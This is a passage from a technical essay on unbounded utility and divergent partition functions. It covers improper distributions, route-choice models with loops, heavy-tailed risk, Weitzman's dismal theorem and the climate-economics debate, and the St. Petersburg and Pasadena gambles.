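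Expected utilities can also still be compared wherever they are finite. A gamble's expected code length, relative to the reference point, is its expected utility multiplied by −α/ln 2. This multiplication only reverses the sign and changes the unit, so code length can't compare gambles that expected utility couldn't already compare. The St. Petersburg gamble, for instance, has infinite expected utility, so its expected relative code length is minus infinity.

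Even for some gambles with finite expected utility, the formula doesn't follow from the finite cases. One example is the gamble that pays k paperclips with probability 1/2ᵏ, which has an expected utility of 2. For every n, this gamble has some chance of paying n paperclips or more. Those outcomes have probability zero in the nth distribution and therefore no code, so the expected code length is infinite for every n. Ranking this gamble requires adopting the final formula directly.

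Sampling fails completely because, as Bioche and Druilhet proved, the probability of any finite set of outcomes goes to zero when probability distributions converge to an improper one. In the example with α = ln 2, about half of the probability is always on the maximum number of paperclips allowed and a quarter on the next largest number. As the maximum rises, this probability moves past every fixed number. The probability of some infinite sets doesn't converge at all. For example, the probability of an even number of paperclips alternates between about 2/3 when the maximum is even and about 1/3 when it is odd. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié explain that an improper limit describes the rescaled weights inside the space, which don't depend on how probability accumulates at the space's boundary.

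One can keep some of probability theory by allowing the total probability to be infinite. *On the proper treatment of improper distributions* (Lindqvist and Taraldsen, 2017) reviews a theory of this kind, in which conditional probabilities are still proper if the condition has finite weight. For example, given that there are fewer than ten paperclips, the probability of nine is 512/1,023. But if a quantity has only two possible values, such as whether the number is even or odd, at least one of them must have infinite weight. In the paperclip case, both do.

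A computer simulation may not reveal the problem. Lindqvist and Taraldsen describe a case with two unknown numbers, where the data concern only their sum and the prior weights are uniform. Each number has a proper distribution given the other, so a program can keep drawing them in turn indefinitely. The draws fluctuate wildly because the two numbers have no proper joint distribution.

The slogan about making the world look like a model also fails. The world can match a proper distribution P exactly, with a KL divergence of zero. With the improper weights w(x) in place of P, the quantity to minimize is Σ g(x) log₂ [g(x)/w(x)]. If α = ln 2, adding one paperclip to every outcome of any gamble g with finite expected utility and finite entropy leaves the entropy unchanged but lowers this quantity by one bit. Each further paperclip lowers it by another bit, so no distribution is the best match.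 The slogan therefore fails even when entropy is fixed, which is the case Wentworth derived it for.

Mixtures are another source of error. Suppose half of the probability is on having no paperclips and the other half follows the paperclip distribution with limit n. For every n, large numbers together have close to half of the probability. But the weight on each positive number, relative to the weight on zero, shrinks to nothing as n grows, so the limiting distribution has all its weight on zero paperclips.

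Bioche and Druilhet use this effect to explain the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox in statistics. A statistician wants to know whether a quantity is exactly zero and gives this a prior probability of one half. Lindqvist and Taraldsen work through a version with one noisy measurement. If the statistician spreads the other half over all real numbers with a uniform improper density of 1, the probability that the quantity is zero after the measurement is at most about 0.285, whatever the result. If she instead uses wider and wider normal distributions, that probability approaches 1.

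Wentworth remarked that people usually know how to handle improper distributions in Bayesian statistics. But in Bayesian statistics the data make those distributions proper, and a utility function doesn't come with data. So Wentworth's reply preserves the ranking of gambles, but it doesn't answer Kokotajlo's objection to treating an unbounded utility function as a model of the world.

### Routes through a network with loops

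Traffic researchers encounter the same divergence even when utilities are bounded above. In a recursive logit model, a traveller chooses a road at each junction based on its cost and the expected value of continuing from the next junction. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (Zimmermann and Frejinger, 2020) explains that this is equivalent to applying the exponential reading to whole routes, where a route's utility is the negative of its total cost. All routes have equal prior weight, and a network with a loop has infinitely many of them.

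Route weights can often still be normalized when a network contains a loop. Zimmermann and Frejinger start with a small network in which four routes, of lengths 2, 3, 4 and 6, connect the origin and destination. They then add a link that creates a loop of length 3.5. With α = 1, each trip around the loop multiplies a route's weight by exp(−3.5), or about 0.03, so the total weight stays finite. The four original routes still have 97% of the probability, and routes that go around the loop at least twice have 0.09%.

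Several loops can behave differently. Suppose a junction has b loops that each cost c and lead back to it, as well as a free exit to the destination. A traveller who makes k trips around loops can do so in bᵏ ways, each with utility −ck, so

Z = 1 + b exp(−αc) + b² exp(−2αc) + …

Each term is b exp(−αc) times the previous one, so the sum is finite only if this factor is below 1, that is, if αc exceeds ln b. With two loops of cost 1, α must exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

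| α | Z | Chance of leaving at once | Average number of loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.37 | 73% | 0.37 |
| 1 | 3.78 | 26% | 2.8 |
| 0.7 | 146 | 0.7% | 145 |
| 0.69 | Infinite | None defined | None defined |

The traveller's preferences are the same in every row, and leaving at once is always the best route. Lowering α causes the divergence because it reduces the penalty for long routes while their number keeps doubling. In a finite outcome space, a low α would only flatten the distribution.

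In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) modelled the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They noted that Z can be infinite even if every step has a cost, but that the best-fitting costs must give a finite Z if the observed trips all end after finitely many steps. However, Oyama (2022) observes in *Capturing positive network attributes during the estimation of recursive logit models* that a computer searching for the best fit may try values that make Z infinite, even when both the starting values and the true ones give a finite Z. For Z to be finite on a general network, the matrix of the links' exponential weights must have its largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, below 1. This roughly means that the total weight of unfinished routes shrinks with each extra step.

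Tran, Mai and Ha (2025), in *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models*, give an example in which no parameter value allows normalization. Their network has two loops whose utilities are negatives of each other. If the utilities are not zero, repeating one of the loops increases total utility without limit. If both are zero, infinitely many routes are equally good. The two loop weights always add up to at least 2, but normalization requires a sum below 1.

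Oyama's remedy is to limit the number of choices a traveller can make, which leaves finitely many routes. With this limit, Oyama could estimate how much greenery attracts pedestrians to a street, where the unrestricted model failed. The limit has little effect when the routes it excludes would have had little weight. In the two-loop example with α = 1, allowing at most 20 loops changes the average number of loops from 2.78 to 2.75. With α = 0.7, the same limit cuts the average from 145 to about 10, although Z is finite without it. With α = 0.5, Z is infinite without a limit, and the average is about 15.7 loops if the maximum is 20 and about 95 if it is 100. The prediction then depends mainly on the limit, just as the paperclip distribution was concentrated just below n.

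Another change to the model removes the divergence without a cutoff. In *A recursive logit model with choice aversion*, Knies, Lorca and Melo (2021) subtract a multiple of the logarithm of the number of options at each junction from a route's utility, to represent people's dislike of too many options and to correct for overlapping routes. If the multiple is 1, each arrival at the two-loop junction divides a route's weight by 3, because there are two loops and an exit. The combined weight of all routes with a given number of loops is then multiplied by (2/3)exp(−α) for each additional loop. This factor is below 1 for every positive α, so the sum converges. Dividing by the number of options at every junction weights each route by the probability that someone choosing uniformly at random would take it, so the penalty acts as a reference distribution.

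## Outcomes weighted by a prior, and the effect of heavy tails

When infinitely many outcomes have equal prior weight, Z is infinite unless utility falls without limit along the list of outcomes. Weighting outcomes by a reference distribution q removes this requirement, because q's probabilities sum to one. Z is then the sum of q(x)exp(αu(x)), which is the expected value of exp(αu) under q. As a function of α, this expectation is the moment generating function of utility.

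Bounded utility always gives a finite Z. If no utility exceeds some number M, exp(αu) never exceeds exp(αM), so its average, Z, doesn't either. For example, with utilities between 0 and 1 and α = 1, Z lies between 1 and 2.72 however many outcomes there are.

If utility has no upper limit, some reference distribution makes Z infinite for every positive α. To build one, choose an outcome with utility at least k² for each k = 1, 2, 3, …, and give it probability 1/2ᵏ, which shrinks too slowly to offset the growth of exp(αk²). Whether Z is finite then depends on how much probability q gives to very high utilities.

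### Three kinds of tail

If Z is finite for one positive value of α, it is also finite for every smaller positive value α′, because exp(α′u) is at most 1 + exp(αu). Z can therefore be finite for every positive α, only up to some critical α, or for no positive α. The table gives an example of each case, with u(n) = n for n = 1, 2, 3, ….

| Reference probability of outcome n | Tail | Expected utility | Z at α = 0.01 | Z at α = 0.5 | Z at α = 1 |
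|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/n! | Thinner than exponential | 1.58 | 1.016 | 2.44 | 8.24 |
| 1/2ⁿ | Exponential | 2 | 1.020 | 4.69 | Infinite |
| Proportional to 1/n³ | Heavy | 1.37 | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

In the first row, Z is finite for any α because n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n) eventually outgrows exp(αn). When α is 3, Z is about 308 million.

In the second row, each term of Z is exp(α)/2 times the one before, so the sum is exp(α)/(2 − exp(α)) when α is below the critical value of ln 2, or about 0.693. At ln 2, every term equals 1 and the sum diverges. As α approaches ln 2, the expected utility of the resulting distribution rises sharply, from 2 under q to 5.7 when α is 0.5 and 318 when α is 0.69.

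Z can also be finite at the critical value. If q is proportional to 1/(2ⁿn²), Z is about 2.83 when α is ln 2. But the resulting probabilities are proportional to 1/n², so the expected utility is infinite.

The failure in the third row is easy to miss. With α = 0.01, the terms shrink until n = 300 and then grow, and from about n = 2,350 each one exceeds 1. But the first thousand terms add up to about 1.02, so the sum seems to have settled by then. A simulation with a million random draws from q would usually show nothing wrong, because on average fewer than one outcome would be above 1,000.

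A distribution can have a heavy tail without following a power law such as 1/n³. For example, if the logarithm of utility is normally distributed, every power of utility has a finite average, but Z is infinite for every positive α.

Whether Z is finite depends on the tail of utility, which can differ from the tail of the outcomes. Suppose n is a sum of money with probability proportional to 1/n³, and utility is ln n instead of n. Then exp(αu) is n^α, and Z is finite whenever α is below 2, because utility has an exponential tail even though n has a heavy one.

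### Breakdown in risk-sensitive control

A finite critical α also appears when utility is the square of a normally distributed quantity. Let X be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let u = X². The density of X is proportional to exp(−x²/2), and multiplying it by exp(αx²) gives exp(−(1/2 − α)x²). If α is below 1/2, this is a wider bell curve with variance 1/(1 − 2α), and Z = 1/√(1 − 2α). The variance is 5 when α is 0.4 and 50 when α is 0.49. At α = 1/2 the curve is flat and represents the uniform improper distribution on the real line.

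The same integral appears in control engineering, with cost in place of utility. A risk-sensitive controller, such as an autopilot designed to avoid large errors, minimizes (1/α) log E[exp(α × cost)] instead of the average cost. A larger α puts more weight on high costs. When costs are quadratic and disturbances are normal, as they often are, this quantity can become infinite at a critical α, which control theorists call the breakdown point. If it is infinite for every available policy, it cannot be used to rank them.

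An interpretation from economics shows why caution can go too far. *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (Christensen, 2019) describes people who distrust their own model of the world and judge each policy by a worst-case alternative. One can picture an opponent who picks the alternative and incurs a penalty of θ for each unit of KL divergence from the original model. This gives the same formula with α = 1/θ. In the example with cost X², an opponent who changes the variance to v raises the expected cost from 1 to v and incurs a penalty of θ(v − 1 − ln v)/2. If θ is 4, the opponent does best by choosing v = 2. If θ is 2 or less, each increase in variance raises the expected cost by more than it raises the penalty, so there is no worst case.

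Many macroeconomic models avoid the problem because their value functions are linear in normally distributed quantities and therefore have thin tails. For more general models with unbounded utility, Christensen proves that a value function exists within a class of thin-tailed functions.

If cost has a heavy tail, the formula fails for every positive α. Such costs are common. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects estimates of the tail index, the number k for which the chance of a loss greater than x shrinks like x^−k as x grows. When the index is 1 or below, the average loss is infinite. Published estimates are 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses, about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents.

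### When expected utility is itself a partition function

So far the divergence has prevented us from turning utilities into probabilities. With a utility function that economists use constantly, the same integral is expected utility. The function is

U(c) = c^(1−η)/(1 − η)

where c is consumption and η, a positive number other than 1, measures aversion to risk. (When η is 1, the function is ln c.) Economists say that it has constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA, because someone with this function has the same attitude to gaining or losing a given percentage at every level of consumption. If η is 2, utility is −1/c, so halving consumption from 1 to 1/2 costs one unit of utility and halving it again costs two.

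Let y = ln c be log consumption. Since c^(1−η) = exp((1 − η)y), expected utility is E[exp((1 − η)y)]/(1 − η). With η = 2 it is −E[exp(−y)], the negative of the partition function of someone with α = 1 whose utility is −y. The tails of log consumption therefore determine whether expected utility exists.

If log consumption is normal with a known mean and variance, expected utility is finite for every η. Geweke (2001), in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility*, showed that expected utility fails to exist if log consumption instead follows a Student-t distribution, which resembles the normal but has power-law tails. As Ñíguez, Paya and colleagues (2012) explain in *On the stability of the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility*, the moment generating function of a Student-t distribution is infinite everywhere except at zero. Expected utility can be finite only when η = 1, because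 it is then the average of log consumption. The possibility of near-zero consumption drives it to minus infinity when η exceeds 1, and the possibility of enormous consumption drives it to plus infinity when η is below 1.

A Student-t distribution with many degrees of freedom looks almost exactly like a normal one, so whether expected utility exists depends on a difference that hardly any data could reveal. Geweke called its existence "fragile" for this reason.

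The problem can arise even for someone who knows that log consumption is normally distributed. If she has to learn its variance from a finite number of observations, her forecast averages over normal distributions with different variances. Under the standard assumptions, that average is a Student-t distribution.

Ñíguez and colleagues propose a different family of distributions, formed by multiplying the normal curve by a polynomial. They fitted it to 598 months of American consumption data, which contained more extreme values than a normal distribution would predict. Expected utility exists for every member of this family because the normal curve eventually shrinks faster than any polynomial grows. But this also makes the far tails thin by assumption, and 598 months of data can't test that assumption.

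### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman applied this result to climate change. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asks how much present consumption people would give up for one extra unit of consumption that they are sure to receive in the distant future. The answer is proportional to the expected marginal utility of future consumption, which under CRRA is E[exp(−ηy)]. The theorem has four premises:

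- Relative risk aversion stays above some positive number however low consumption falls. CRRA utility meets this condition.
- The logarithm of future consumption, after climate damage, is a known average plus a random shock multiplied by an unknown scale s. In the climate case, s plays roughly the role of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide.
- People learn about s from n observations, starting with prior weights proportional to 1/sᵏ.
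- Consumption has a floor. Its level depends on λ, the rate at which society would trade consumption for a lower risk of its own extinction.

For any n and k, the value of the sure unit therefore goes to infinity as λ does. Raising λ lowers the floor, which approaches zero in the limit.

The proof compares two factors as s grows. After n observations, the weight on large values of s shrinks like 1/s^(n+k). With normal shocks and η = 2, expected marginal utility for a given s grows like exp(2s²). If n + k is 20, the product of these two factors is about 0.003 at s = 2, 0.02 at s = 3 and 54 million at s = 5. More data increases the power of s, but the exponential eventually outgrows any fixed power. Even shocks confined to a fixed range lead to the same result, because an unknown scale can stretch that range indefinitely.

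Weitzman thought the danger was more than theoretical. He used 22 published studies of climate sensitivity and a rough allowance for further releases of greenhouse gases to estimate the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at about 5%, and above 20°C at about 1%. He described these figures as crude.

### Is marginal utility really infinite at zero?

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, replied the same year in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009), arguing that the theorem's conditions are too limited to cover many kinds of uncertainty. A later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), goes through the conditions one by one, beginning with the utility function. Suppose an asteroid might destroy all consumption and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. CRRA utility with η above 1 implies that society should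 pay even if the probability of impact is 10^(−1,000,000). Real societies accept tiny risks of extinction when removing them would be ruinously expensive, so Nordhaus concludes that near-zero consumption must be extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) uses a simple model in which warming of T degrees reduces consumption from 1 to 1/(1 + T), so with η = 2 marginal utility is (1 + T)². It compares an exponential distribution for T with a Pareto distribution, which has a power-law tail. Both give about a 10% chance of warming above 4.5°C, but expected marginal utility is 13 under the exponential distribution and infinite under the Pareto. Pindyck then assumes that marginal utility stops rising once consumption falls to some low level. The table gives expected marginal utility for several such levels.

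| Consumption at which marginal utility stops rising | Exponential distribution | Pareto distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 12.2 | 11.0 |
| 1/11 | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 1/16 | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 1/100 | 13.0 | 62.6 |
| 1/1,000 | 13.0 | 298 |
| Never | 13 | Infinite |

Any cap makes the value finite, and if the cap is low enough, the value is higher under the thin-tailed distribution than under the fat-tailed one. Pindyck concludes that fat tails don't by themselves justify spending more on preventing climate change.

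The same table supports Weitzman's reply. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) agrees that the infinity is easy to replace with a finite number, but says that the number then depends on details of the cap that nobody knows. Moving the cap from 1/100 to 1/1,000 multiplies the answer by almost five under the Pareto distribution, while the last few caps make no visible difference under the exponential.

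Weitzman's own floor behaves the same way. If η is 2, a λ of 100 puts the floor at about 1% of present consumption, and a λ of 1,000 puts it at about 0.1%. Given a 0.5% chance of a civilization-ending catastrophe, society should give up 33% of its consumption to remove the risk if λ is 100, and 83% if λ is 1,000. Values of a statistical human life suggest a λ of around 100. Weitzman expects λ to be much higher for civilization as a whole but has no way to measure it.

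### Cutting off or measuring the tail

One can cap the warming instead of the utility function. Nordhaus uses 400,000 years of ice-core data from Vostok in Antarctica to estimate an upper limit of about 12°C per doubling of carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide causes warming, but warming also releases carbon dioxide, so the historical correlation between the two overstates climate sensitivity and can serve as an upper bound. In Pindyck's model, warming of 12°C would leave consumption at 1/13 of its present level, so marginal utility could not exceed 169.

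Weitzman had anticipated this move. Even if physics limits the warming, no one knows how much damage extreme warming would do, so the limit on temperature doesn't reliably limit the loss of welfare. Chen and Wang similarly warn that, in models of financial risk, bounding a heavy tail or replacing it with a lighter one can produce unstable or misleading results.

Another dispute is about which quantity has a heavy tail and how heavy that tail is. Pindyck's Pareto distribution is heavy-tailed in temperature, but the logarithm of consumption has only an exponential tail, so expected marginal utility is infinite only if η is at least 4/3. If η were 1.2 instead of 2, expected marginal utility would be 10 without any cap. Nordhaus makes the same general point, that a power-law tail in consumption does not cause divergence unless risk aversion is also high. If log consumption has a Student-t distribution,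 as in Weitzman's leading example, expected marginal utility is infinite for every positive η.

To estimate the tail, Nordhaus examined falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Most of the worst falls came from wars and turmoil in commodity prices. He fitted a Pareto distribution and concluded that expected marginal utility would be infinite only if η were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally find. This is useful evidence about national disasters, but it doesn't settle whether expected marginal utility is infinite. Fitting a Pareto distribution to consumption assumes that the logarithm of consumption has an exponential tail, which is the point in dispute. The data also contain no worldwide collapse, and Weitzman argues that we can learn little from past data about events more extreme than any on record.

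### Can an infinite value guide policy?

Taken literally, the theorem seems to imply that society should spend nearly everything it has on preventing climate change. Pindyck finds this advice neither useful nor credible, and Weitzman doesn't defend it. He interprets the infinity as a formal sign that the treatment of extreme outcomes can outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis.

The literal reading also goes beyond the mathematics. Only the value of the first sure unit of future consumption becomes infinite. If society could guarantee the future even 1% of present consumption on top of whatever else it has, marginal utility with η = 2 could never exceed 10,000 times its present level, so its expected value would be finite. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a large guarantee is worth nearly everything, although it puts no limit on the value of a first small one.

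Nordhaus objects that the theorem contains no policies. A cost-benefit analysis compares what happens with and without some action, and this difference can be finite even when the total is infinite. Suppose the worst asteroids would destroy everything and nothing could stop them. They would make expected utility infinitely negative under every policy, but would not affect which policy to choose. The objection is sound, but it helps only where policy leaves the worst outcomes unchanged. Cutting emissions is supposed to make extreme warming less likely, so the tail doesn't cancel out of that comparison.

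Weitzman advises running the analysis with many assumptions about extreme damages and telling policymakers how much the answer varies. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) also finds no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

Extreme outcomes can dominate a decision even when every total is finite. In *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, Quiggin (2018) attributes around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to tail risk. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change calls outcomes with a probability of up to 5% "extremely unlikely", and Quiggin points out that most risks people insure against, such as car crashes, are in the same range.

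## Gambles without a finite expected value: St. Petersburg and Pasadena

In the climate debate, whether expected utility diverges depends on tails that nobody can measure. The St. Petersburg gamble leaves nothing to measure, because its rules fix every probability and every utility. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, which has probability 1/2ⁿ, the player gets a prize of utility 2ⁿ. The expected utility is

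EU = 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite. Yet every prize is finite, and most are small. The player gets a utility of 2 half the time and at most 4 three times out of four. (The coin could also land tails for ever, but the probability of this is zero.)

### The missing uniform distribution

Every outcome contributes 1 to this total, so under the value-weighted reading, every positive integer would need the same probability, and no probability distribution can assign that.

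Suppose the St. Petersburg gamble is cut short, so that the player gets nothing if the first N tosses all land tails. The expected utility is then N, and the value-weighted distribution is uniform on the integers from 1 to N. When N is 20, half of the expected utility comes from tosses 11 to 20, although the chance that the game lasts that long is below one in a thousand. When N is 1,000, half comes from outcomes whose combined probability is below 1 in 10¹⁵⁰. As N grows, any fixed outcome's share of the expected utility approaches zero.

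Moving the zero of utility normally changes this reading, but it doesn't help here. If every utility rises by 10, the contributions become 6, 3.5, 2.25 and so on, approaching 1, so their total is still infinite.

### Bernoulli's repair and Menger's reply

Nicolaus Bernoulli posed the problem, with prizes in money, in a letter of 1713. His cousin Daniel published a solution in St. Petersburg in 1738, later translated as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954). In Daniel's version, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the player gets one ducat if that happens on the first toss, two if on the second, four if on the third, and so on. The expected payout is infinite, but Nicolaus thought any fairly reasonable man would gladly sell his chance for twenty ducats.

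Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging utilities instead of ducats. He supposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. For someone who owns nothing else, the prizes then have utilities of 0, ln 2, 2 ln 2, 3 ln 2 and so on. Their average is ln 2, so the gamble is worth two ducats. Bernoulli put its worth at about three ducats for someone who owns ten, four for someone who owns a hundred and six for someone who owns a thousand. By the same formula, it is worth twenty only to someone who owns nearly 300 billion. The Swiss mathematician Gabriel Cramer had made a similar proposal in 1728. He calculated that the gamble is worth about 2.9 ducats if utility is the square root of money.

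These repairs work only for these prizes. Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that larger prizes make the expected utility infinite again. For Cramer's square root, prizes of 4ⁿ are enough. For a logarithm to base 10, the prizes can be 10 to the power 2ⁿ, which starts at 100, 10,000 and 100 million. In general, if utility has no upper limit, then for every n some prize has a utility of at least 2ⁿ, and a gamble that offers each of these prizes with probability 1/2ⁿ has infinite expected utility. Modern versions therefore state the prizes in utility. Changing the probabilities doesn't rule out an infinite expectation either. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.6, utilities of 2ⁿ have an average of 6, but utilities of 2.5ⁿ have an infinite one. Seidl (2013), in *The St. Petersburg Paradox at 300*, shows that suitable changes to the winnings, utilities or probabilities can either remove the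 paradox or restore it.

Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, argues that Menger was wrong to think logarithmic utility sets no finite limit on what someone will pay to play his game. The game pays a person with wealth W the amount W exp(2ⁿ) − W. Even the smallest prize is more than six times her wealth, so she could stake everything she owns and be certain of a profit. But if she borrowed enough to pay about 7.4W for a ticket, heads on the first toss would leave her with nothing. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so she would refuse to pay that much.

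Peters is right that someone with logarithmic utility would pay only a limited price for Menger's game, but the limit comes from the danger of ruin. At any lower price, her expected utility is still infinite. Varma (2013), in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, restores Menger's argument by comparing the game with a sure payoff instead of asking what she would pay to play. She would give up any guaranteed sum for a free ticket.

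### Why no price is fair

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, argue that the St. Petersburg gamble has no fair price, finite or infinite. Their argument relies on dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it is sure to turn out at least as well and might turn out better.

The gamble that stops after N tosses is worth N. The full gamble pays the same if heads comes up by then and more if it doesn't, so it is worth more than N. This is true for every N, so the full gamble is better than any prize of finite utility.

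Suppose that something is better than every finite prize, such as Russell and Isaacs's examples of a priceless artwork or true love. Someone who traded it for a St. Petersburg ticket would be certain to end up with a finite prize, so keeping it dominates the trade. Everything she could offer for the ticket is therefore worth either more or less than the ticket.

An imaginary outcome cannot fill this gap, although it can for simpler bets. A bet that pays one dollar when a die shows six is worth a sixth of a dollar, even though no coin has that value. But an outcome exactly as good as the St. Petersburg gamble would have to be better than every finite prize. It would then be better than anything the gamble could pay, and so better than the gamble.

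The same reasoning rules out infinite numbers as prices. The hyperreal and surreal numbers include infinite numbers that we can add and compare like ordinary ones. Suppose the gamble is worth one of these, H. Getting utility H for certain is better than every possible prize 2ⁿ, so by dominance it is better than the gamble, which was supposed to be worth H. A smaller infinite number, such as H/2, leads to the same contradiction. Only another St. Petersburg ticket could be a fair price, and even swapping tickets causes trouble for principles of rational choice.

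Someone could resist the argument by rejecting dominance for gambles with infinitely many outcomes. *Complex Expectations* (Hájek and Nover 2008) reports a proof by Terrence Fine that the standard axioms are consistent with any finite value for the St. Petersburg gamble. A person could therefore value the gamble at 5 without violating the axioms. But she would then prefer the version that stops after six tosses, which is worth 6, even though that version never pays more than the full gamble and sometimes pays less.

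### Gambles that mix gains and losses

The alternating St. Petersburg gamble uses the same coin but gives utility (−2)ⁿ, so the player loses 2, gains 4, loses 8 and so on. Goodsell (2025), in *Symmetries of Value*, writes its expected utility as

−1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − …

The running total alternates between −1 and 0 forever. Reordering the terms can't produce a finite total, because each new term changes the running total by 1. But reordering can send the total to plus infinity, by adding two gains for every loss, or to minus infinity, by adding two losses for every gain.

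In the Pasadena gamble, which the philosophers Nover and Hájek (2004) introduced in *Vexing expectations*, the player gains 2ⁿ/n if n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n if n is even. The first six results are 2, −2, 2.67, −4, 6.4 and −10.67. Multiplying each by its probability gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

In the order of the tosses, this sum approaches ln 2, or about 0.69, but Riemann's result on reordering means that other orders can give any number. To reach 2, for example, we can add the gains 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on until the total passes 2, which takes eight terms. We then subtract 1/2, add more gains until the total passes 2 again, subtract 1/4, and repeat the pattern. Because the gains have an infinite sum, the remaining ones can always bring the total back above 2, so we eventually subtract every loss. The total converges to 2 because the terms shrink towards zero.

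Nover and Hájek imagine that the rules are written on a stack of cards, one card for each possible result. Someone drops the cards and picks them up in a different order. The game hasn't changed, but anyone who adds up the terms in the order of the cards now gets a different value for it.

A natural reply is that the tosses themselves supply the correct order for adding up the terms. *Putting Expectations in Order*, a response to Nover and Hájek, defends a version of this view. It argues that standard decision theory is right to be sensitive to order, and that the theory's real problem with the Pasadena gamble is that it gives several conflicting verdicts. The paper considers the alternating gamble harder, since fixing the order doesn't give that gamble a value.

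But the tosses aren't essential to either gamble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes a dart that lands at random on a line from 0 to 1. The player gets the first result if it lands in the first half, the second if it lands in the next quarter, and so on. Each result has the same probability and utility as before, but a single throw determines which one the player gets, so the results have no order in time. If a gamble is just a probability distribution over outcomes, the order of the tosses can't affect its value. Someone who relies on that order must explain why the coin and dart games should have different values, or why the coin's order should also apply to the dart game.

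### What exactly is undefined?

We can avoid dependence on order by adding up the gains and losses separately and then subtracting. Terms with the same sign can't cancel, so each sum has the same value, finite or infinite, in any order.

| Gamble | Sum of gains | Sum of losses | Total in order of tosses | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Petersburg | Infinite | 0 | Infinite | Plus infinity, so no finite value |
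| Alternating St. Petersburg | Infinite | Infinite | Swings between −1 and 0 | Undefined, and no order gives a finite total |
| Pasadena | Infinite | Infinite | ln 2 | Undefined, and every number is the total in some order |

In all three gambles at least one of the two sums is infinite, so utility isn't integrable.

The difference between an infinite and an undefined expectation matters for choice. Expected utility ranks the St. Petersburg gamble above every sure prize. It doesn't rank the Pasadena gamble above or below anything, including a utility of 0 for certain. It also can't explain why the Altadena gamble, which pays one unit more than Pasadena whatever happens, is better than Pasadena. Fine's proof covers these gambles too, so the standard axioms even allow someone to value Pasadena above Altadena. (Goodsell uses further axioms to derive values of ln 2 for Pasadena and −1/2 for the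 alternating gamble.)

### Could anyone really offer such a gamble?

Many people have replied that no one could ever face these gambles. Shapley (1972) argues in *The Petersburg Paradox* that no rational person would believe the promised payoff. Richard Jeffrey wrote that anyone who offers the gamble is a liar, because he is pretending to have an indefinitely large bank.

If the bank's money is limited, the expected payment is finite and surprisingly small. Suppose the prizes are in dollars and the bank has 2⁴⁰ dollars, about 1.1 trillion. If the first heads comes after toss 40, the bank pays out everything it has. The first 40 prizes contribute one dollar each to the expected payment, and all the longer runs together contribute one more, for a total of $41. Doubling the bank's wealth adds only a dollar. With a bank of about $34 million, the expected payment is $26, close to the $25 that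 the philosopher Ian Hacking thought few people would pay to play. Doubt that the bank could pay the largest prizes could therefore explain why people offer so little.

Time may also run out, since a player who tosses once a second will die before a long enough run of tails can finish. Using the dart instead of tosses removes this difficulty. Stating the prizes in utility removes some of the difficulty about money, since a prize could be an experience or extra days in heaven. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that a game with a limit is a different game, so we can't infer the value of the unlimited game from its finite value.

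Having infinitely many outcomes is not a problem in itself, either. The same edition describes a hypothetical life insurance policy that pays $1,000 for every birthday a child lives to see, with no maximum age. The chance of reaching each further birthday falls fast enough that an insurer could calculate a finite price.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more general reply from Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson, that the St. Petersburg gamble is contagious. Even if someone thinks an offer of the gamble is almost certainly false, any positive credence that it is genuine, multiplied by the gamble's infinite expected utility, is still infinite.

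This reply works only if the player has some credence in a gamble without a limit. A one-in-a-million credence in a version that stops after 1,000 tosses adds only 0.001 to expected utility, although its largest prize has 302 digits. Let cₙ be the player's credence that she would receive the payoff for toss n if the coin produced it, and suppose she otherwise gets 0. The expected utility of a St. Petersburg offer is then c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …, and similar sums apply to the other gambles.

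| Credence in result n | St. Petersburg | Alternating | Pasadena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 for every n | Infinite | Undefined | Undefined |
| 1/n | Infinite | Undefined | 0.82 |
| 0.9ⁿ | 9 | −0.47 | 0.64 |

The first row is Hájek and Smithson's case. In the middle row, the player's credence in the larger prizes falls towards zero, so she gives no credence to a bank without limits. Her expected utility from the St. Petersburg offer is still infinite, which is a difficulty for the objector. In the last row, doubt grows quickly enough to make every sum converge absolutely. The value-weighted reading of the St. Petersburg offer then works too, and gives the outcomes probabilities of 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on.

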